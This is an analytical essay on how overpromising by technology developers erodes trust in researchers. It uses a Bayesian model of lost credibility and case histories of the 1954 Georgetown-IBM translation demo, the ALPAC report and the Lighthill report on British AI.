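# Overpromising by technical developers and its effect on researchers' influence over policy

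## How a missed promise can cost researchers their influence

Overpromising, in technology policy, means telling a government that a technology can do more, or will arrive sooner, than the evidence at the time supports. Governments often hear such claims because they pay for much of the research, buy many of the products and regulate others, and because the people who know a new technology best are usually the ones building it. When a promise fails, the official who believed it may trust the person who made it less. The larger worry is that the official will also trust other researchers less, including some who never made the promise, and will then ignore good evidence.

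A *developer* is a person, laboratory or company that builds a technology and makes claims about it. An *adviser* is a researcher who gives policymakers evidence or judgement, with or without an official post. A *policymaker* is an elected or appointed official who decides on law, regulation or public money. In practice the developer and the adviser are often one person. For his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. One of them, under the pseudonym Lloyd Fluidic, described a researcher advising a research council, a public body that funds science, that soft robotics deserves money. The council issues a call for proposals in wording the researcher supplied, and the researcher then applies and wins the grant. This is one man's bitter account, and Galanos allows that the people who do well out of such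 a system may also be the better scientists.

Researchers' double role as scientists and fundraisers affects what policymakers hear. Sociologists use the term "certainty trough" for a pattern in which the people who produce knowledge doubt it because they have seen how messy the work was, the people who merely use it are confident, and outsiders with rival commitments doubt it too. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that scientists who are raising money become users of their own results. The same person can be cautious in the lab and certain in front of a funder without feeling any contradiction. A policymaker who meets the scientist only as a fundraiser cannot easily learn about the doubts.

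### Four kinds of gap

Claims fall short in different ways, and an official has reason to draw a different lesson from each.

An *overstated capability* is a false or unsupported statement about what a system does now. Outside auditors found that a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, already widely used in hospitals, missed most cases of sepsis and raised many false alarms. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites this as one of several examples from AI. Epic could have known better, because it could have collected the evidence.

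A *missed date* is a forecast that gets the timing wrong. In the early 1990s, a leading British company in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, expected to run clinical trials in 1996. Some years after that date, Brown and Michael's interviewees considered the earlier optimism naive. Surgeons did not transplant a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient until 2022. Similarly, Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they arrived years later than he led people to expect.

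A *broken commitment* is a failure to act as promised. If a company pledges to let outside experts test a product before release and then releases it without that testing, nobody can blame the difficulty of the engineering. The company controlled whether the testing happened, so the failure is evidence about its honesty or its organisation.

A *warning that did not come true* differs from other missed promises because the people who issued it may be glad that the disaster didn't happen. The warning may have been foolish, or someone may have heeded it and removed the danger. If someone gave a disaster a one-in-ten chance and it didn't happen, that alone also doesn't show the estimate was wrong.

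In all four cases it helps to judge the promise separately from the result. Overpromising means claiming more than the evidence supports, which anyone can check when the claim is made. Underdelivering depends on what happens afterwards. The result alone doesn't show whether someone overpromised, because careful forecasts sometimes fail and reckless ones sometimes succeed.

### Checking a claim against a demonstration

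Officials can't judge that a claim has failed until someone has defined what would count as success. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, describes three steps for checking a claim. The first is to decide whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim exactly, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports that claim or only a narrower one. For example, a high score on a school mathematics test is decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

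The third step turns on five kinds of validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the reading someone puts on a test score. The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. Some developers have cited high scores on it as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Against that claim, the five questions run as follows:

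- *Content validity*: does the test cover all the relevant cases? GPQA covers three sciences and leaves out most other sorts of reasoning.
- *Criterion validity*: do the scores agree with an established standard? Someone would have to compare them with other accepted tests of reasoning, or with real graduate examinations.
- *Construct validity*: does the test measure the thing in the claim? A multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis, and test-taking skill can raise a score.
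- *External validity*: does the result carry over to other settings? Developers would need results on logic puzzles, say, or philosophical argument.
- *Consequential validity*: what happens when people act on the score? A hospital or ministry may take it for general expertise.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA mostly supports the modest claim that a model answers hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find that the claim that it answers specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, and that GPQA largely fails to support the claim of general reasoning. A model may well reason better than the test can show. The difference between a model's ability and the evidence for it matters to governments because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already draws on benchmark performance to classify the risk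 of AI models.

### How belief falls after a miss

When a clear claim has clearly failed, an official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much to lower her trust. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a policymaker initially gives a source a 0.7 probability of being reliable. Claims from reliable sources come true 90% of the time, and claims from unreliable ones 30% of the time. Before she has seen whether any of the source's claims come true, she should give its next claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

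The claim fails. Claims from a reliable source fail 10% of the time, and claims from an unreliable one fail 70% of the time. The chance that the source is reliable and the claim fails is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that the source is unreliable and the claim fails is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability she gives to the source being reliable falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.21) = 0.25, and the probability she gives to its next claim being right falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. A second failure would lower the probability that the source is reliable to about 0.05.

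| Record of the source | Belief that it is reliable | Belief in its next claim |
|---|---|---|
| No claim tested yet | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One miss | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Two misses | about 0.05 | about 0.33 |

A source loses trust faster than it regains it. With these numbers, each broken promise divides the odds that the source is reliable by seven, while each kept promise only triples them. The source therefore needs two kept promises to make up for one broken promise, and four to make up for two.

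The drop is steep because the calculation assumes that reliable sources hardly ever miss. If they hit their dates only half the time, as may be true of ambitious engineering, one miss lowers the official's belief that the source is reliable from 0.70 to about 0.63, and she keeps listening. Warnings with a stated probability should do even less damage. Suppose a reliable source says "10%" when the true chance is 10%, and an alarmist says "10%" when it is 1%. If the disaster does not happen, her belief that the source is reliable falls from 0.70 to about 0.68. An official who remembers only that the experts predicted a disaster will wrongly lower her trust in them much further.

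### Spillover to people who promised nothing

The discount can also fall on an adviser who did not make the claim. If the official can tell the adviser from the developer and thinks their reliability is unrelated, the adviser stays at 0.70. If she sees only "the scientists", she applies the developer's 0.25 to the adviser too, and the adviser's next piece of evidence starts at 0.45 through no fault of the adviser. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is exactly as reliable as the developer, the adviser falls from 0.70 to about 0.48. This transferred loss is called *spillover*. When one person is both developer and adviser, no loss is transferred and the discount is fair.

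A missed promise can cost a whole field its influence, though it doesn't always. When gene therapy disappointed, critics began to doubt biotechnology in general, and Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, counts the US Food and Drug Administration among them. Brown and Michael asked people who had lived through the xenotransplantation disappointment about stem cells, the next great hope. A biotechnology researcher close to the laboratory work predicted that stem cells would meet the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon thought they would face fewer, and the head of a patients' organisation reported that patients had simply moved their hopes to stem cells. In this small sample, the insiders generalised from the failure, while the hopeful users mostly did not.

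The model also leaves out much about real officials, whose loss of trust researchers have measured in experiments. An official who wants a programme to go ahead can treat each missed promise as bad luck, while one who never wanted it can treat the first miss as proof against it. The model also assumes that somebody notices the miss and that the claim was definite enough to fail. Joly observes that broad promises, such as a technology that will feed the world, face no test of validity. He also criticises the "hype cycle", a consultancy's chart on which every new technology passes through inflated hopes and a trough of disappointment, because it makes disappointment look inevitable and leaves nobody answerable for the promise.

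### Why researchers promise so much

The *sociology of expectations*, a branch of research on science and technology, explains why people make strong promises despite the damage a missed one can do. Statements about the future attract money, recruit allies and push rival options aside in the present. Joly describes how this usually happens. A new technology has to displace an old one before it works well, and for that it needs funds that others are also seeking. Its promoters name an urgent problem and offer the technology as the solution. The option becomes a promise, then a requirement, and finally something no country can risk missing.

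Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs profit from the first rise in share value, while investors, patients and policymakers are hurt by the later failure, often after the entrepreneurs have moved on to a newer field. Thais, writing about AI research, defines hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous support in experiment or theory. She puts much of the responsibility on researchers themselves, whereas other writers look first to the press. She argues that plentiful money with short deadlines creates a "novelty trap", a term she takes from the scholar Steve Rayner, in which researchers exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down its safety problems. Her starkest example is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark to get better figures for its marketing.

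Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020 and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more common. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, measured how often 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary" and "unique", appeared in 13,520 funded and rejected applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. With the applicant's record and other factors held constant, the predicted chance of funding was 11% for the least promotional proposals and 21% for the most promotional.

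The correlation between promotional words and funding does not prove that hype wins grants. Proposals with more of these words also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, so some of the language may accurately describe original work. But Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a proposal's originality, by that same measure, and its funding, which gives some reason to doubt that reviewers see through the language.

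Many of Galanos's interviewees admitted to exaggerating slightly to secure funds. One said that British funders once assessed final project reports but lacked the staff to continue. Researchers who miss a promise to these funders may face no consequences, because nobody records the failure.

### What there is to lose

Influence on policy is harder to define than a grant. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. These can be sorted into three groups. In the first, research is used directly, when a finding leads to an application or answers a question that a decision-maker has asked. In the second, research changes how people see a problem, as its ideas spread into general discussion or as researchers, journalists, officials and interest groups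 work on the problem together. In the third, research supports a position already taken or serves as a tactic, as when an agency funds a study to deflect criticism.

A missed promise will probably damage some of these more than others. Direct use depends on officials believing the source, so the arithmetic above applies most closely to it. Ideas that have become common sense are usually no longer linked to their authors, and an official can't easily discount a source she has forgotten. Using research to support a position already settled hardly requires belief, so a politician who likes the conclusion may still find a discredited developer useful.

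Weiss thought policymakers rarely use research directly in any case. Direct use requires an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances", including a well-defined decision, people with authority to make it, an issue that turns on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and offend no strong interest. Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research and policy, draws the same lesson from an earlier article by Weiss, that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. So when a government ignores researchers after a famous failure, the failure is only one possible explanation, and the government may not have been listening much before. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, offers another, that the government once listened to a small circle of scientists, but individual scientists now have less influence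 because the policy process is more open and has more technical staff.

How much influence an adviser loses over a missed promise depends partly on the kind of advice they gave. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, contrasts two roles. An *issue advocate* uses evidence to narrow the choice, often to one preferred option. An *honest broker* clarifies or adds to the options and leaves the choice to the official. Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he criticizes "stealth" advocates, who present a preference as though it followed from the science. An advocate who has promoted only one technology loses a lot of influence when it disappoints, while a broker who set out several options, with the conditions for each, depends less on the success of any one of them.

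In a later essay, Pielke concedes that a single person can rarely act as an honest broker on a contested issue, because everyone has biases and nobody knows enough. He recommends committees with good connections to policymakers. Others doubt the ideal itself. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science, adopts the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. It proposes the "thoughtful partisan", who accepts this and still tries to help solve the common problem instead of narrowing the choice. An official who knows which constituency an adviser serves can discount the advice from the start, and has less reason to feel deceived if a claim later fails.

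## Machine translation and the ALPAC report, 1954–1966

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language into another, is a standard example of a technology whose developers promised too much and lost support as a result. The usual account is roughly right that researchers in 1954 forecast working machines within five years, that the machines didn't come, and that in 1966 a committee of scientists persuaded the American government to stop funding the work. But it overstates the link between the forecast and the cuts. Officials also kept listening to researchers. They asked a new group of them for advice and followed half of it.

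### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions a few seconds later. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University in Washington, where Léon Dostert ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics. Dostert had interpreted for Eisenhower during the war and set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, but left convinced that a small working experiment would do more good than further theory. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into a program.

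The dictionary had 250 entries, with stems and endings counted separately, and there were six rules. Dostert and Garvin chose the 60 or so sentences in advance, most of them about chemistry. A historian of the field, Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed from the surviving dictionary entries how the program handled them. The example that reporters liked best was the stem *ugl-*. The Russian words for "angle" and "coal" are almost identical, and in the form that means "of angle" or "of coal" they become *ugla* and *uglya*. The program split each into the shared stem and an ending, and then went through these steps:

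1. The entry for *ugl-* held two English words, "coal" first and "angle" second, and the code 121.
2. Code 121 set off a rule: check the next item, take the first English word if that item carries code 221, and take the second if it carries 222.
3. The ending *-a* carried 222, so *ugla* gave "angle". The ending *-ya* carried 221, so *uglya* gave "coal".
4. The ending also had a code of its own, 131, which in this case supplied the word "of" and put it in front. "Magnitude" followed by *ugla* came out as "magnitude of angle".

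This works because the two words happen to take different endings. Many ambiguous words, such as *luk* ("onion" or "bow") and *mir* ("world" or "peace"), have the same endings in either sense, so no code on an ending can separate their meanings. A decade later, two of the four systems sampled in *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's review of the field, still printed "onion/bow" and "world/peace" and left the reader to choose.

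Other codes worked only for the sentences in the demonstration. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", because in his one sentence with that verb he appears late for work. The program would have mistranslated any sentence in which the verb after his name meant "constitutes". It used what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery" to translate "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". It chose "constitutes" because of the code on "compounds", the word next to the verb, although the subject is "science".

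The 1954 program allowed each word at most two English meanings, and its rules hardly looked beyond the neighbouring word. It didn't distinguish nouns from verbs, and the sample contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. More dictionary entries would have let it translate more sentences of the form "X is prepared out of Y", but ordinary text needed a different method. Georgetown's own researchers reached the same conclusion, and when they later had money for a full project, they dropped the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months.

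### Dostert's forecast

In IBM's press release for the demonstration, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", referring to the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He also guessed that about a hundred rules might be enough to translate scientific and technical writing in general.

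Dostert was careful about the scope of his forecast, but his timeline of three to five years was reckless. He had no evidence for it, because the demonstration covered only sentences its designers had picked. He was no more cautious a year later, when he wrote that the experiment had not borne out the need for people to edit the text before or after translation.

The newspapers mostly repeated what IBM gave them, though a close reader could find caveats. The Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) reprints the press release almost word for word. On the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, mentioned the 250-word vocabulary but saw "no foreseeable limits" to how many words the machine could store. In the Christian Science Monitor, Kenny (1954) reported that IBM and Georgetown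 expected "brains" for all languages within a few years. The New York Herald Tribune reported that the machine would eventually cope with a sentence about a woman who taxis her plane on the apron and then goes home to do the housework. Hutchins suspects that the reporter invented this example. Two days after Kenny's article, the Monitor ran a cooler editorial pointing out that a language has several hundred thousand words.

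*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that Georgetown had no official support for further work until June 1956, and that people at the time attributed the grant to Soviet interest, since a Moscow institute had read about the demonstration and built its own system. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) provided the funds through the National Science Foundation (NSF), about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, was an old friend of Dostert's. The promise helped to raise money, but so did fear of the Soviet Union and Dulles's friendship with Dostert.

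Other researchers in the field were annoyed from the start. They disliked hearing of research through the newspapers, thought the system far too incomplete to show, and suspected that the computer had simply stored some of the English sentences whole. Hutchins thinks this suspicion was reasonable for the sentences outside chemistry. Dostert's group had therefore lost some standing among its peers before any official had reason to complain. In 1961 Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start a company, showed a conference in Britain excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda, and her team then refused to try any other Russian text. Georgetown was not involved, but its group faced suspicions of rigged demonstrations for years afterward.

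By then Dostert's predicted date had passed. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown tried to produce translations that people could use, and found that human editors had to repair the output. The repaired translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human ones.

### A committee of researchers

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSF had paid for most American work on machine translation. In October 1963 the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three for a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (Hockett resigned within the year), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and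 David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. The agencies were still taking advice from people who knew the field, but Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with its progress.

The members agreed that an agency could justify such research either as work in a challenging field relevant to its mission or as development with a clear promise of early savings, better performance or meeting an operational need. They decided that the motive for most of the spending had been practical, so they judged machine translation only by its practical benefit.

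Dostert's forecast probably did most of its damage by shaping how ALPAC judged the research. He and others had won support by offering a useful machine, so the committee asked whether the machine was useful. It applied the same test to groups that mainly wanted to understand grammar.

### What the committee found

Much of the report is about human translators, and the committee found no shortage of them. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that paid specialists to translate at home, had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. When the committee wrote to 45 information offices that had complained of a lack of translators, 25 answered, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. Most of the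 offices that were short of translators had no authorised posts to fill. The committee also cited studies showing that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee thought it unreasonable to spend heavily on improving such a small trade. But by the committee's count, the agencies had spent $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, less than two years of the translation bill, so a working machine would have paid for itself quickly. The case for stopping therefore depended on the finding that no such machine was near.

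The Air Force ran a machine translation service at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Its computer translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day, yet the average document took 109 days to come back and urgent ones took 44. Outside contractors needed 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand words, or about 75 days for a document of average length, and the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The ALPAC committee explained that the delay came from documents waiting for typing, editing and the insertion of figures and equations, not from the translating program. Editing and page make-up accounted for over 70% of the cost, so a faster computer would have changed very little.

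The committee compared costs for an imaginary agency with 50 analysts who together read 11 million Russian words a year. It offered the figures "with diffidence", and the estimate for glossaries is rough.

| Way of translating | Quality, as ALPAC rated it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output with human editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
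| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

Raw output was by far the cheapest option, so the committee had to ask how well it served readers. To measure quality, Carroll had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well, rate single sentences from human and machine translations on nine-point scales. They rated how intelligible each sentence was without looking at the original. To rate accuracy, they read the translation, then the original (or, for the undergraduates, a careful English version of it), and rated how much the second reading added to what they had understood. A higher rating meant the translation had lost more of the meaning. Readers of raw machine output also took about twice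 as long as readers of a human translation.

The committee used Carroll's reading times to calculate how many readers it took for raw machine output to cost more than human translation. Per thousand Russian words, human translation from the Joint Publications Research Service cost $21.60 and raw output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. Each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours to read the raw output, which at $10 an hour came to 80 cents. The saving was gone once eighteen people had read the document, and one agency distributed 90% of its translations in 175 copies each.

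That sum depends heavily on the reading times. The committee also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research in which readers of raw output were only 21% slower, though they understood 25 to 29% less. Using the 21% figure moves the break-even point to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. The committee also treated 175 copies as 175 readers, though elsewhere in the report it worried about translations that nobody reads. If most copies went unread, raw output may have been the cheapest choice for anyone willing to accept it.

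The ALPAC report's evidence on editing was also thin. In its own trial, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Many said the output helped them with technical terms. Hutchins faults the committee for playing this down and quoting at length one physicist who had hated the job. He is right about the emphasis, but even a neutral reading of the trial gives no reason to prefer editing machine output to translating from scratch.

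### Was the committee fair?

Hutchins also disputes the $20 million figure. It includes about $1.5 million for work that had little to do with machine translation or took place abroad, and smaller sums for conferences and the committee itself. These items total less than $1.6 million. The rest of his correction depends on a judgement that much of the military money, perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's share, was spent on computer equipment. He concludes that American research on machine translation may have cost closer to $12–13 million, and he agrees that the return was poor.

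The most often repeated complaint about the ALPAC report concerns its comparison of four then-current systems with the 1954 system. The committee printed passages from the four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. They read badly: one rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another contained "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope". The committee then listed sentences from the 1954 system and invited readers to notice that these were more readable.

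Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw. The four systems were translating an article that nobody had prepared them for, while the 1954 program was built to produce a fixed set of sentences. Two of the four were also still experimental, which the committee didn't mention. The objection is sound, but the committee did describe the 1954 sentences as simple or selected text, and wrote that such results had been "deceptively encouraging". It was warning readers against the kind of demonstration that Dostert had staged. Even without the comparison, the costs and delays would support its conclusion that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

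### What the report ended, and what it didn't

Some machine translation projects lost their funding or ended before the ALPAC report came out in 1966, and others continued for years afterward. Georgetown, the group that had made the famous promise, received no funding after 1963. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. In an article for the journal Science on the committee's work, Nelson (1967) still counted Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions with projects, so some work evidently continued at Georgetown without the old grants.

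Large-scale US government funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and Hutchins holds the ALPAC report responsible. The report probably had such influence because nearly all of Carol Weiss's conditions for the direct use of research were present. The agencies that funded the work had asked for the advice, they had a definite choice to make, and the answer depended on measurable costs and speeds. Only a handful of research groups stood to lose.

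Georgetown's reputation suffered longest, partly because many critics wrongly assumed that its later systems still used the 1954 method. The rest of the field suffered too, including people who had thought the 1954 demonstration premature. For years afterwards, Hutchins writes, an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". Some of this damage seems to have spilled over from Georgetown, but the other groups also deserved some of the blame. Predictions of imminent breakthroughs were common throughout the decade, and many researchers had accepted polished automatic translation as the goal. Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more careful, telling the committee that the machines would work some day but that it was "anybody's guess" when. The committee quoted him in support of its own pessimism.

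The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language using computers, as a science, without asking for practical translations in return. It also wanted funding for practical improvements to translation, including glossaries like those at a West German military translation office. In a small trial there, translators without a computer-made glossary took 66% longer on average than those with one.

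Some of the scientists who reviewed the report feared that, "read in isolation", it might end support for computational linguistics too. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science and public policy, therefore passed on a supplementary statement from Pierce. Pierce asked for $2.5 to 3 million a year, enough for four or five centres. That is more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation, if Hutchins's lower total is right. Hutchins believes that the report nonetheless damaged American work on multilingual computing well beyond machine translation, while Europe and Japan moved ahead.

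Later events only partly supported the committee's judgement. Hutchins (2005), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, records that the US Air Force installed a new system, Systran, in 1970, and that the European Commission adopted it in 1976. Systran's designer, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project, and a forerunner of Systran probably produced one of the four samples that the committee presented as typical. The output was still rough, but the committee had given too little weight to readers who would accept rough text if it came quickly. It had also considered only the American government's need for translation from Russian, whereas the demand that revived the field came from European institutions, bilingual Canada and companies selling abroad.

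The committee judged the timing much better than Dostert did. Good automatic translation of ordinary text took decades more, and it did not grow out of Garvin's rules or the linguistics that the committee wanted to fund. Around 1990 a group at IBM, the company that had hosted the 1954 demonstration, reported experiments with a system that used statistics from large collections of text and no grammar. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started the field, had drawn his own ideas from information theory and wartime code-breaking.

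## The Lighthill report on British AI research, 1972–1973

Six years after the ALPAC report, the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, had its own doubts about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess the field. He found most of its hopes disappointed, and British funding for basic AI research soon dried up. Researchers had certainly promised too much. But the council's own computing experts still wanted to spend more on AI in 1972, and quarrels at Edinburgh, the main British centre, probably did as much as broken promises to decide the outcome.

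### What the researchers had predicted

Herbert Simon, an American economist who helped found AI research, made some of the boldest forecasts. In 1960 he expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought computers would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and he expected more people to end up as "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers". Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes these forecasts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM.

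Simon had little evidence for claims this wide. With Allen Newell he had built a program that proved theorems and another, the General Problem Solver, that was meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. Proving theorems did not show that a program could run a purchasing department. John McCarthy of Stanford, another founder of the field, thought that faith in such all-purpose schemes had led people to publish predictions with dates. In his response to Lighthill, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he wrote that it would be a great relief to everyone else if the inventors expressed their hopes more guardedly.

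Haigh points out that over-optimistic predictions from the same years about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually came true and were then surpassed.

### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill's subject was fluid dynamics. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted someone from outside AI, and Lighthill gave the job about two months of reading, letters and conversations. The council published his report in 1973 with replies from four British scientists, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume. Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

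- *Category A*, advanced automation, covers machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating, or working out a chemical's structure from measurements.
- *Category C*, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covers computer models that help to explain how brains and minds work.
- *Category B*, for "bridge" and also for "building robots", covers programs that copy a human ability without doing a useful job. Lighthill's examples included robots that stack blocks and programs that play chess. He thought this work worthwhile mainly for what it contributed to A and C.

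Lighthill wrote that most AI researchers confessed to disappointment, and that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Within category A, he called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and cited the ALPAC report on machine translation. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like members of an English county club. He criticised category B most harshly, where robots needed large amounts of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes.

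As late as 1972, some respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought it wise to compare such forecasts with the record of earlier ones. He believed programs worked only when their designers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject.

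### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities becomes too large for any computer to handle as a problem grows. A program that must find the right sequence of *r* steps, with *n* options at each step, faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possibilities.

With 10 options at each step, there are 1,000 three-step sequences, 10 billion ten-step sequences and a million billion fifteen-step sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs a thousandth of a second to check every three-step sequence, under three hours for the ten-step sequences and about 32 years for the fifteen-step sequences. A computer ten times as fast can manage only one more step in the same time, so faster machines help very little. Adding knowledge can make the problem worse by giving the program more options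 to consider. With 20 options instead of 10, there are about a thousand times as many ten-step sequences.

The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for where the program should look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who replied to Lighthill, gave the example of going to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. If a good heuristic cuts the options at each step from ten to three, the fifteen-step problem shrinks to about 14 million sequences, which take 14 seconds to search. However, a heuristic can also cause the program to discard the right answer.

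Lighthill accepted that heuristics (rules of thumb) worked, but he objected that people had supplied them, so the intelligence in a chess program was the programmer's. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that this was beside the point, because finding out how to put such knowledge into a program was one of the aims of the research. He also thought nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve. Lighthill's calculation shows that blind search fails on large problems, but not that programs could never learn their own heuristics. Sutherland admitted that how they might do so was an unsolved problem.

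### The replies, checked against the text

McCarthy objected mainly that the three categories left out what AI researchers chiefly studied, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person or a machine. The report supports his objection, because Lighthill justified category B by its usefulness to the other two and gave no reason why a general theory of intelligence couldn't be worth having for its own sake. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". Donald Michie, who founded Edinburgh's AI group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics.

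Lighthill's categories also made it hard for category B to get credit for anything. Expert systems are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. In *Reply to Lam* (1990), Jackson complained that counting them as automation meant nobody could use their success to defend mainstream AI. Lighthill had treated the best program of his day similarly. Terry Winograd's program held a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table and stacked them on command. Lighthill admired it and agreed that it could be called a robot, but credited its main contribution to the study of human language.

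Some of the critics' other complaints are weaker. McCarthy wrote that Lighthill had put computer chess under automation, but Lighthill discussed it under category B. McCarthy also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Lighthill exaggerated when he blamed a "failure to recognise the implications", but he also described the field's turn to heuristics. McCarthy conceded that some people had been over-optimistic for a while. Michie complained that Lighthill listed leading Americans in his acknowledgements without asking for their opinions. Lighthill had thanked people for published work as well as for letters and conversation, so the list was accurate but easy to misread.

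Michie's complaint about robots is more serious, though his two accounts don't quite match. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had never asked to see the robotics work at Edinburgh. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) recalled that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but didn't want anyone to run it or explain it to him. By either account, Lighthill condemned robot-building without seeing Britain's best-known robot in operation.

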